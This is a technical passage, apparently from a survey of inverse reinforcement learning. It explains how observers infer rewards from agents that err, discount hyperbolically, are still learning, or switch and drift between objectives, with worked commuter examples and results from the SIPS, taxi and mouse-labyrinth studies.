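Even with β(s), mistakes remain independent and the best action remains the most common. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that human errors are systematically correlated over time. Its model applies the noise to whole policies, giving higher probability to those with higher expected return, and then uses a person's actions to update its estimate of which policy they are following. If someone has taken the long way round three times, the model makes a fourth time more likely, while the ordinary Boltzmann rule still predicts the short way. But the model takes the reward function as known, so it can predict a person's habits but can't show whether taking the long way is a habit or a preference.

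Other models treat errors as systematic. *Human irrationality* changes the equation for the action values so that the agent is too optimistic, too averse to losses or too focused on immediate reward, with one parameter for the strength of each bias. Such an agent can make the same mistake every time it returns to a state. That can badly distort the inferred reward, but it doesn't explain why the agent would act differently in the same state. Something in the planner has to vary over time if a fixed goal is to produce inconsistent behaviour beyond independent noise.

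*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent whose plan changes while its goal stays fixed. One test world is a maze with three gems, one of which is the goal, and keys that each open one door. An agent may head for its gem, find that it needs another key and turn back to fetch it. It then walks through the same cells in opposite directions, although its goal has not changed.

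If each wasted step is an independent mistake with probability 12%, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 42,000, so an observer using the Boltzmann rule has a strong reason to look for another goal. Lowering β makes the detour more probable but every other step less informative. If the agent plans only a few steps ahead, one short-sighted plan explains the whole detour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent first draws a random budget, the number of states it will examine before it acts. Very small and very large budgets are unlikely. It then searches for a route, usually examining the states that seem to lie on the shortest path to the goal. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan, and it plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

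Their inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), runs this process in reverse. It keeps several hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, SIPS extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the observed steps. It doesn't need to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL that used Boltzmann action noise. The ordinary version computed action values from randomly sampled states. The other was given all the trajectories in advance and focused its computation on the states in them. Each cell below gives the percentage of trials in which the method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and then three quarters of the trajectory.

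| Test world | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann, ordinary | Boltzmann, advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53, 67 | 33, 92 | 42, 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74, 74 | 33, 33 | 44, 80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78, 91 | 42, 56 | 73, 96 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65, 87 | 5, 5 | 94, 100 |

The ordinary baseline was at chance in the maze and intrusion worlds because its calculation hadn't converged, so those results reflect how much computation a full policy requires more than any fault in the noise model. The baseline with advance access is a better test of the noise model, and SIPS had mixed results against it. SIPS was ahead early in three worlds but behind in all four by the three-quarter point. It still gave the true goal a higher probability in the three larger worlds, though this may partly reflect the choice of β = 1 for the baseline. The test also favoured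 SIPS because its own planner had generated the suboptimal trajectories. On trajectories from five human pilot subjects, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task.

SIPS had a clearer advantage in matching human judgement. Eight people watched ten trajectories and guessed the goal as each unfolded. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann baseline. In one case the baseline still favoured the wrong gem after the agent had turned back, because under Boltzmann noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its own actions. Both methods assume a constant goal, so neither allows for the possibility that the agent might have changed its mind about which gem it wanted.

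### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two kinds of mistake to this limited planning. At each step, the agent has a small probability of carrying out an action it didn't plan. It may also confuse its goal with a similar one and correct itself later. In one of their animations, an agent trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks builds "paer" and then fixes it.

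They asked people to watch such animations and pick the most likely goals at various points, and analysed answers from 18 people for the maze and 27 for the block-spelling task. The full model correlated with average human judgement at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task, higher overall than the Boltzmann model or versions with one kind of mistake removed. In one maze animation, the agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem. Viewers recognised red as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door on the way to it, while the Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. When the agent built "paer", the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there than "pear".

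The Boltzmann model did as well or better in some conditions. It matched viewers slightly better on mistaken actions in the maze and did well on short-sighted plans in the spelling task, where the agent could undo its mistakes in one or two moves. Independent noise therefore seems adequate to explain brief mistakes but not long detours. Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model to the same judgements they used to score it, but the full model's advantage held across most parameter settings. These correlations measure how well a model matches viewers' interpretations, which could be wrong about a real agent.

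The confused goal is hard to classify. While the agent builds "paer", it acts sensibly for the goal it has at that moment, so by the earlier definition of suboptimality it makes no mistake. Alanqary and colleagues call it a mistake because the agent still keeps its original goal and can return to it. Their model contains both an intended goal and a current goal, so whether the agent erred or changed its objective depends on which of the two the observer treats as the agent's own.

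### Preferences that reverse as the options come near

The way an agent weighs delayed rewards can cause the same difficulty, even without any confusion. With the usual exponential discounting, bringing two options a day nearer multiplies both values by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Many studies suggest that people and animals discount in a way closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t.

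Suppose k = 1 per day and the agent chooses between a reward of 10 on one day and 15 on the next. Five days before the smaller reward, the options are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and 15/7 ≈ 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. On the day of the smaller reward, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10. Its preference reverses when the smaller reward is one day away.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she joins, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

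Her behaviour depends on how she handles the reversal. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent doesn't foresee the reversal, so she buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees it and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would act the same way.

The reward function is the same throughout, so by the earlier definition the naïve agent's objective has not changed. Whether she makes an error by going home depends on which discount weights we use to judge her choice. By her weights at the counter, going home after joining loses 2. By her weights after joining, exercising would lose 1. If we use the earlier weights, she has a stable aim and a bias that stops her from achieving it. If we judge each choice by her weights at the time, she is right to go home, and her mistake was to buy the membership on a false forecast of her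 own behaviour. We can't settle this from the record of her choices, because the disagreement is about which of her preferences should count.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting would see her buy a membership and go home, and would probably infer that she likes having one. Knowing how she discounts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the observer knows that she is naïve, with k = 1 and β = 2, and can watch her make these choices as often as necessary. Two very different rewards then predict exactly the same behaviour:

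| Reward | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| She likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, buying looks 1 unit better than going home when she is at the counter, and going home looks 1 unit better than exercising once she has bought. She therefore buys 88% of the time, and then goes home 88% of the time. But for an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, the best policy is to buy and exercise under the first reward, and to buy and go home under the second. An assistant trying to serve her long-term interests therefore couldn't determine from her choices whether to encourage her to exercise.

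Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Even unlimited data from a naïve or sophisticated agent with Boltzmann noise determine its action values only up to a constant in each state. If the agent discounts exponentially, all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies. If it discounts in any other way, then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, unless the agent's weight on a reward one step away equals γ.

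The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, so observing the agent in other environments may help. If the benefits of exercise were immediate, the woman who wants to be fit would usually exercise, and the woman who likes having a membership would usually still go home.

### Bounding the error without modelling it

An observer may know how large an agent's error can be without knowing what causes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* works out what a known limit on a weaker agent's error adds to the evidence from an optimal agent's behaviour. In a simple case, the optimal agent takes action A, and a weaker agent whose total shortfall is at most ξ takes B. The optimal agent's choice shows that r(A) ≥ r(B), and the limit on the weaker agent adds that r(A) − r(B) ≤ ξ. Adding the weaker agent's choice therefore limits how large the difference can be. This holds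 whether noise, habit or short-sightedness caused the error.

When an agent keeps returning to the same state and its total shortfall is limited, a mistake it makes often can lose only a little reward each time. At the commuters' fork with γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Someone who takes the worse road every morning and falls short by at most 2 in total can lose no more than 0.2 a morning. If she takes it half the time, the limit is 0.4 for each wrong choice. The weaker agent adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one. The same is true if ξ is at least 1/(1 − γ), because no shortfall can be larger when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that including weaker agents never reduces the data needed for estimation, and can greatly increase it when they choose at random.

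Without an optimal agent for comparison, an observer can no longer tell from the bound which action is better. An observer who treats the alternator as tossing a coin every morning, and knows that he falls short of the optimum by at most 2, can conclude that the roads differ by no more than 0.4 but not which one he prefers. Tightening the limit only reduces the largest possible difference between the roads, which brings the observer closer to concluding that he is indifferent.

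## A fixed objective pursued by an agent that is still learning

A newcomer to the commuters' town takes road A for ten mornings because a colleague told her to. The drive takes 30 minutes. On the eleventh morning she tries road B, finds that it takes 20, and drives that way from then on. If her reward is minus the number of minutes she drives, her reward function stays the same throughout, but her policy changes and her shortfall drops from 10 a morning to zero.

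Her twenty choices are identical to the switcher's, so an observer could read them as a change of preference or as indifference. If she was learning, both readings are wrong, because B suited her better all along. Learning also implies that her behaviour improves by a single standard, and several methods use this improvement to infer the reward.

### Inferring the reward from improvements

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that an observer watches a series of policies π₁, π₂, …, each better than the last under one unknown reward. They also assume a particular way of improving. At each update, the learner works out the action values of its current policy, including a bonus for randomness, and applies the Boltzmann rule to them:

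$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big).$$

An ordinary Boltzmann agent uses Q\*, but this learner judges each action as if it would follow its old policy afterwards. Jacq and colleagues show that an observer who knows two successive policies, β, γ and the transition probabilities can work backwards to a reward:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\ln \pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, D_k(s')\Big].$$

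Here D_k(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in s′, a measure of how much the policy changed there. The learner undervalued actions leading to states where its old policy was poor, and the second term corrects for this. The result matches the true reward up to "shaping", which adds some amount f(s) when the agent acts in s and subtracts γf(s′) when it reaches s′. Along any path, all of these amounts cancel except the first, so shaping doesn't affect which policy is best.

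In a small gridworld, a learner that moved at random scored −19.7, and one update raised its score to 0.72. From these two policies, Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the maximum possible.

But for any two policies that give every action some probability, the formula returns a fixed reward under which the second improves on the first, even if the learner's objective changed between them. Two policies therefore can't show whether the agent was learning. A third policy provides a check, because the rewards from the two updates should agree up to shaping if the objective stayed fixed.

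The algorithm for real records uses this agreement. It fits a policy to each batch of behaviour, computes a reward from each pair of successive policies, and looks for the single reward closest to all of them, allowing each pair its own shaping. Jacq and colleagues try to minimise any remaining disagreement, but a large disagreement could also be a sign that the objective changed.

They tested the algorithm on learners that improved in different ways, giving the observer 1,000 state-action pairs per update. The observer assumed a β of about 1.4, while the true value for the first two learners below was about 3.3. To score the observer, they took the best policy under its inferred reward and evaluated that policy with the true reward.

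| How the learner improved | Updates seen | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did worse only with Q-learning, a method that updates action values from experience, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

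In tests on simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues scored the learner's first observed policy as 0 and its last as 1. Observers trained on the inferred reward scored 1.40 to 1.54 on three robots, partly because the learners had stopped early. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the method inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

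### Treating each change as a step uphill

People who are learning sometimes get worse before they get better. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) therefore drop the requirement that each policy be better than the last. They assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, though a step that is too large can still lower performance.

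At the fork, let θ be the log-odds of taking B and let g = r(B) − r(A). With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \pi_t(A)\,\pi_t(B)\, g.$$

If a commuter goes from taking B 50% of the time to 60%, θ rises by 0.41. With η = 1, this gives g = 1.62, which predicts she will take B 69% of the time after the next step. If she drops back to 50% instead, no single g explains both steps. The least-squares estimate is then 0.03, so the observer again concludes she is nearly indifferent.

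In the general method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer chooses the weights that best predict the changes in the policy. If the observer sees only behaviour, they first fit a policy to each batch, then estimate the weights and the learning rates in turn. Unknown learning rates make the test at the fork much weaker because η may differ at every step. Any series of moves towards B then fits a fixed preference for B, and only a move back towards A counts against it.

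Ramponi and colleagues report that their method recovered the reward weights in a gridworld even when the learner didn't follow the gradient. It also found a useful reward for the hopper, where Jacq and colleagues' method had failed. But the comparison was uneven, because Ramponi and colleagues gave their method just two relevant features for the hopper, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the other method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

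Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, remove the need for hand-picked features. A learner may follow each policy for only one short episode, which provides too little data to estimate that policy. So they group consecutive episodes into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle, starting from the policy fitted to the previous bundle. They then train a neural network to assign rewards that would explain the changes from one fitted policy to the next. The method assumes that the learner follows the gradient with a small, known learning rate.

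They tested it on a 7 × 7 grid with 5,000 episodes in bundles of 15. A new agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 episodes, without waiting for the learner to finish. The estimates varied most for squares that the learner rarely visited.

Larger bundles provide more data but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but with their settings it is informative only if successive policies differ by less than about 0.002 percentage points in every state. The evidence for the method is therefore the experiment on one small grid. The bundles also don't show whether the agent was still learning or its objective was changing. Sivakumar and colleagues fit one reward to all of them, but an observer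 could fit a separate reward to each and describe the same record as a series of changed objectives.

Watching several learners can help with this. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, study an observer who sees many agents start from random points and take noisy gradient steps to increase the same reward. They also analyse how well the observer's estimate tracks the reward when it jumps at unknown times. This analysis also appears in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

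With a fixed reward, learners who follow the same policy should take the same next step on average, whatever the date. If newcomers in May and September start with the same policy, but the May group drifts towards B and the September group towards A, learning under one fixed reward can't explain both, so either the reward or the roads must have changed. A single learner provides little evidence of this kind because she seldom returns to exactly the same policy.

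### How much a learner reveals

Giles and Chan asked whether an observer could learn more from an agent that is still learning than from one whose policy never changes. Their observer simulates what the learner would have experienced under each candidate reward. After each episode, the simulation updates the learner's estimated action values and predicts its next choices. The observer gives more weight to the rewards whose simulations predicted the actual choices well.

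In their simplest example, action A usually produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. Suppose the agent values the fruit it wants at 1 and the other at −1, and that β = 2. An experienced agent that wants apples chooses A 98% of the time if ε = 0 and 69% if ε = 0.4. If ε = 0.5, it chooses A 50% of the time, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it wants. A learner's first choice also reveals nothing, because it has no idea yet which action is better. But if it takes its first result at face value, then for any ε it repeats the action 88% of the time after getting the fruit it wants and switches 88% of the time after getting the other. With enough noise, the learner's reaction to a single fruit is more informative than two choices by the experienced agent.

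Watching an agent learn can even distinguish rewards that lead to the same final behaviour. Giles and Chan built a world with four states and four possible rewards, which differed only by shaping. A Boltzmann agent with a fixed policy behaves identically under all four, so observing it gave no information about which reward was the true one. With a learner at β = 5, the observer became practically certain of the true reward within 500 episodes. This works because shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, but a learner that has tried only one of them has included the shift in only that action's estimate. The method therefore depends on knowing that the learner's estimates all start at zero, since the observer would lose this clue if they already included the shift.

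The results were less one-sided in a 5 × 5 gridworld with a hole, two rewarded cells and 25 possible rewards. The learner was more informative at β = 2, but the fixed-policy agent was more informative at β = 10. In small random worlds, a single episode from the learner revealed less than one from the fixed-policy agent, but the learner's whole record could reveal more. Giles and Chan explain that an experienced agent's actions repeatedly give strong evidence about one thing, what it considers best, while a learner's reactions to different experiences give weaker evidence about many things.

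Wrongly assuming a fixed policy harmed the observer's inference. With 25 equally likely rewards, the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. This had barely risen after 181 episodes from a learner that the observer took to be experienced. The earliest episodes did the most harm, and later ones became more informative as the learner approached the behaviour the observer expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording their demonstrations. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced agent as a learner, was about as harmful.

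A wrong model of learning often still helped. Giles and Chan varied λ, which sets how far the learner relies on the rewards that actually followed an action (λ = 1) rather than on its current estimate of what comes next (λ = 0). When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. That is five times the starting value, although it leaves most of the probability on wrong rewards. The worst mismatches did no better than assuming a fixed policy. All of these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer always knew β. (General results on misspecified models come later, with the assumptions about time.)

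*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the idea that learners reveal more. The paper first considers any learner whose average loss per step shrinks to zero. An observer can always find out which action is best for such a learner by predicting that its latest action is the best one, but no method can guarantee more. The learner might choose the best action from the start and never try another, and then the observer can't tell whether the alternatives are slightly worse, much worse or equally good.

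An observer can learn from early mistakes only if the learner makes them and they depend on how much each action is worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates that converge on the true values. Their observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action and estimates rewards from the logarithms of those frequencies. The average error shrinks to zero under their assumptions, which include a known β and action probabilities that don't become too small. They conjecture several other guarantees for this learner but don't prove them.

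This method ignores the order of the choices, so later choices can only dilute early mistakes. Suppose that B is better than A by 1 and that β = 2. A newcomer takes A on her first ten mornings, then learns the travel times and takes B 88% of the time. Using her average behaviour, the observer would estimate B's advantage as −0.12 (the wrong sign) after 20 mornings, 0.67 after 100 and 0.96 after 1,000. A roughly correct model of how she learns could give a much better estimate from the same 20 mornings.

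*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that an observer can recover the rewards that fit an optimal agent from suboptimal behaviour alone, if that behaviour covers enough of the possible situations. The results don't rely on improvement over time, so they don't help to distinguish learning from a changed objective.

### When learning and changed wants look alike

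If an agent is learning, its shortfall should keep shrinking under some non-constant reward. The newcomer passes this test with any reward that favours B. The alternator fails because no reward can make both the move from A to B and the move back an improvement. But the switcher also passes, even if she really changed her mind, because the observer can choose a reward that favours her final choice.

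The circumstances of the switch can help show whether the driver learned something or changed her objective. To learn that B is quick, she must have driven it or heard about it, so a switch straight after a trial trip suggests learning. If she has started to care more about speed, she should also choose faster roads on other trips, which she has no reason to do if she has only learned how long B takes.

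Exploration interrupts steady improvement. Suppose the newcomer knows that A takes 30 minutes and thinks that B is equally likely to take 20 or 50. Trying B adds 5 minutes on average to that morning's trip. If B takes 20, she saves 10 minutes on every later trip, and if it takes 50, she goes back to A. The trial is worthwhile if she has at least two more mornings to travel. If B turns out to take 50, her record shows a single trip on B among many on A. That trip looks like a mistake or a brief change of objective, although it was the best choice given what she believed.

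Jacq and colleagues allow for exploration by making the learner's choices random, but a deliberate explorer chooses B because she doesn't know how long it takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann rule is not a model of exploration. An observer who relies on that rule would count her choice of B as evidence that she likes it. The same caution applies to the mice described in a later section, whose inferred rewards shift while they are still in training.

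Forgetting reverses the improvement. If the newcomer comes back from a long holiday, can't remember the turning for B and takes A again, she does worse by her own unchanged standard. An observer looking for steady improvement would infer a new preference for A. The learners in Giles and Chan's experiments can't forget like this because they give old and recent experience equal weight.

The hardest case is an agent that is learning what it likes. Giles and Chan mention a listener who doesn't know how much he enjoys a genre until he has tried it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. Let r̂_t(a) be the listener's estimate at time t of how much he likes genre a. If he follows the Boltzmann rule, his choices are

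$$\pi_t(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \hat r_t(a)\big).$$

An observer can treat r̂_t as an estimate of fixed tastes that the agent is still discovering, or as the reward itself, which changes with the agent's tastes. Both interpretations predict the same choices at every moment, so observing more of these choices cannot distinguish them. Requiring r̂_t to settle eventually doesn't help, because changing tastes can settle too. Showing that each change followed something the agent heard doesn't help either, because listening to jazz can create a taste for it as well as reveal one.

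The two explanations differ in what the listener would have enjoyed earlier. If jazz was always worth 8 to him and pop only 5, he lost 3 each time he chose pop before he discovered jazz, and a service that recommended jazz sooner would have helped him. If he came to like jazz only by listening to it, he may have lost nothing, judged by his tastes at the time, and the same recommendation would have changed what he wanted.

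## An objective that changes over time

If the listener acquired his taste for jazz by listening to it, his reward function changed, and the observer needs more than one reward to describe him. A reward that can change freely at every step fits any record of behaviour, so the observer has to limit how it changes. The usual options are a single abrupt change, switching among a few recurring objectives, and gradual drift.

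### Break, switching and drift

With a single break after step τ, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r^{(1)} & \text{if } t \le \tau \\ r^{(2)} & \text{if } t > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The switcher fits this with τ = 10. Her old objective never comes back, so the observer has to learn the new one from her later choices alone. (Economists look for breaks like this in shopping records, as a later section describes.)

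With switching, the agent has K objectives with rewards r₁, …, r_K, and a hidden variable z_t gives the number of the active one:

$$r_t = r_{z_t}, \qquad P(z_{t+1} \ne z_t) = q.$$

In the simplest version, the objective z_t follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each next objective depends only on the present one. If the objective changes with probability q at each step, a regime lasts 1/q steps on average. Objectives recur, so an observer who has learned what the agent wants in one regime can use that knowledge when the same objective returns.

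With drift, the reward is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps u_k, each of which assigns a reward to every state, and the weights take small random steps:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{k,t} \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

A small σ means slow drift, and σ = 0 gives a fixed reward.

All of these models use the order of the choices. Suppose a commuter always takes the road she currently prefers, is equally likely to start with either preference, and has q = 0.05. She would produce the switcher's exact record about once in 100 tries, whereas someone tossing a coin would produce it about once in a million. She would almost never produce the alternator's record (about 1 chance in 10²⁵). With q = 0.95, that record has a probability of 19%. The switching model can therefore fit the alternator too, if he reverses his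 preference nearly every morning, but it is more believable that he takes road B on some days to drop a child at nursery.

### Whether the agent foresees the change

An agent's current behaviour may depend on what it expects to want later. Suppose that road B is open only to people who buy a permanent pass for 5, and that a commuter with γ = 0.9 prefers B to road A by g a morning. If she plans as if this preference will last, the pass is worth g + 0.9g + 0.81g + … = 10g to her, so buying it shows that g is at least 0.5. If she instead knows that after each morning she has a 10% chance of permanently losing her preference for B, the pass is worth g/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3g, so buying it shows that g is at least 0.95.

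The same purchase thus implies a preference nearly twice as strong if she foresees the change. She might even buy the pass while she still prefers A. If she expects to prefer B by 1 a morning from tomorrow, the pass is worth 9 to her today, and an observer who assumes she doesn't look ahead would conclude that she already prefers B.

In a switching model, an agent that doesn't foresee its changes has the action values

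$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_k(s'),$$

where k is its present objective. An agent that foresees them, and cares about what it will want then, has

$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a) \sum_{j} P(j\mid k)\, V_j(s'),$$

where P(j|k) is the probability that objective j comes next. This second agent is pursuing a fixed reward over the larger state (s,k), like an animal that plans for its own thirst. An agent could also foresee a change and still judge the future by what it wants now, as the sophisticated agent does when she decides not to join the gym.

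Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, give a reason to assume that an agent doesn't foresee changes in its reward. In their model, the reward can switch because of circumstances that the agent discovers only on arrival, such as a toll that has just come into force. The agent can't plan for these circumstances, so it prepares a separate policy for each reward and changes policy when its reward changes. The labyrinth studies below make the same assumption, although a mouse could presumably learn that its thirst comes back.

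### Assigning time steps to regimes

Fitting a switching model requires estimating both the reward for each objective and when that objective was active, and each estimate depends on the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the rewards, uses it to estimate when each objective was active, then uses those estimates to refit the rewards, and repeats.

The expectation step calculates, for every time step t and objective k, a weight

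$$w_{t,k} = P(z_t = k \mid \text{whole record, current estimates}).$$

This weight is high if objective k makes the action at t probable and also fits the steps before and after. The maximisation step then refits each reward, counting every action in proportion to its weight:

$$r_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{r} \sum_t w_{t,k} \ln \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here π_r is the Boltzmann policy for reward r. The same step sets q to the expected share of time steps followed by a switch. Each round never makes the record less probable, but the process can get stuck at a poor solution, so Nguyen and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

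Suppose a commuter takes roads A, A, B, A, A on five mornings. She has two possible objectives, one favouring A by 1 and the other favouring B by 1, and takes the road she currently favours 88% of the time (β = 2). If q = 0.1, the expectation step gives only a 13% probability that she preferred B on the third morning, so the trip was probably a slip. If q = 0.4, the probability rises to 79%. A switching model with Boltzmann noise therefore allows both explanations, and q largely determines how it divides the odd choices between them. Five mornings are far too few to estimate q. Longer records help, but the estimate also depends on how many objectives the observer allows and whether the noise follows the Boltzmann rule.

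Ng and Russell left open whether behaviour that no single reward can explain might follow different rewards in different places, and Nguyen and colleagues developed their method to answer that question. They let the probability of a switch depend on the agent's state instead of using one value of q. After EM has finished, their method finds the most probable sequence of objectives and divides the record wherever the objective changes.

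They applied this to 59 taxi trips between the same two points in Singapore, on a network of 193 road segments. They used two objectives because, when they tried three, two of the rewards were similar. One reward favoured going straight to the destination and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers heading straight for the destination almost never changed objective, while those on a detour tended to keep their objective at low speed and change it at high speed.

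The model assigned the trips a higher probability than one that kept a single reward throughout each trip. But Nguyen and colleagues scored both models on all 59 trips, including those they had used for fitting, so this wasn't a held-out test. The role of speed also suggests that the driver's objective may not have changed. A driver who always wants to arrive soon may take a detour while traffic is slow and abandon it when the road clears, in which case speed belongs in the state.

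### Drifting rewards in a labyrinth

Most of the evidence on changing objectives in animals comes from one dataset, which Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected for *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Ten thirsty mice spent seven hours in the dark with access to a branching maze of 127 nodes. One end node had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice, which were not thirsty, explored the maze without a port.

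Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, fitted the drift model to these mice. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward maps with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the maps fixed. All runs share the same weights at each second after the mouse enters the maze. This makes sense only if the runs follow a similar course, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to select similar ones, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. They fitted the model to 80% of these runs and used the rest to choose the number of maps.

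For the thirsty mice, held-out likelihood began to level off at two maps, and a third map repeated one of them. One map rewarded the water port and the other rewarded home, the entrance to the maze. The weight on water started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than the port. For the other mice, two maps gave the highest held-out likelihood. One again rewarded home. The other rewarded many places in the maze but not home, so Ashwood and colleagues called it an "explore" map. For both groups, the model predicted held-out runs much better than two standard methods with a fixed reward.

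Ashwood and colleagues attribute the decline in the water weight to satiation and fatigue. But on such a short timescale, the mice may have just been following a plan to drink and then go home. A reward machine with one node for "hasn't drunk" and another for "has drunk" could represent this plan without any change in the reward. Because the selected runs follow a similar course, the time since entry is a good predictor of whether a mouse has already drunk, and in the drift model it could be substituting for that missing part of the state.

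### Switches that depend on history

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to discrete switches with a model called SWIRL. As in the taxi study, the probability of a switch depends on where the agent is. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on both the previous and current locations, so arriving at the water port can be worth more than staying there.

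Their first test used a simulated agent that alternated between seeking water and going home on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent got water only once per visit and tended to change objective after reaching its target. All the switching models predicted held-out behaviour better than a model with a single reward, but only the full version of SWIRL recovered the true rewards accurately. A model that correctly assumes several objectives can therefore still infer the wrong ones if it has the wrong kind of memory.

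For the thirsty mice, Ke and colleagues divided the record into 238 stretches of 500 steps, far longer than the selected runs of about 20 steps in the drift study. They fitted the model to 80% of the stretches and tried two to five objectives. With three, the model produced a water map, a home map and an exploration map. The full model's held-out likelihood levelled off only beyond four objectives, but the fourth split exploration into two similar maps, so they kept three for simplicity. Location-dependent switches and longer memory each improved held-out likelihood, and the full model did better than a model with a single reward.

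The best evidence for this interpretation is where the segments end. Ke and colleagues didn't give the algorithm the location of the port or the entrance, yet the water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port and the home segments typically ended at the entrance. Simpler versions produced many rapid switches and some "water" segments in which the mouse never reached the port. The maps don't fit their names exactly, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, the exploration map gives 0.7 for arriving at the port from elsewhere. For a mouse already there, it gives 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving.

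Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena. An earlier analysis had divided the mice's movements into "syllables" such as grooming, sniffing and pausing. Ke and colleagues treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. Their data had nine syllables and 159 sequences of 300 steps. They present a solution with five objectives, and those that rewarded pausing became more common late in the recordings, when the mice had slowed down.

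The fixed-reward baseline in this experiment looks too weak to support a strong conclusion. Its held-out log-likelihood was −2.206. If this is the average natural logarithm per step, it is slightly worse than guessing uniformly among nine syllables, which scores −2.197. Because Ke and colleagues merged repeated syllables, the next syllable always differs from the current one, and guessing uniformly among the other eight would score −2.08. A fixed reward for each pair of successive syllables could have matched how often one follows another, so the poor score probably reflects how they specified or fitted the baseline.

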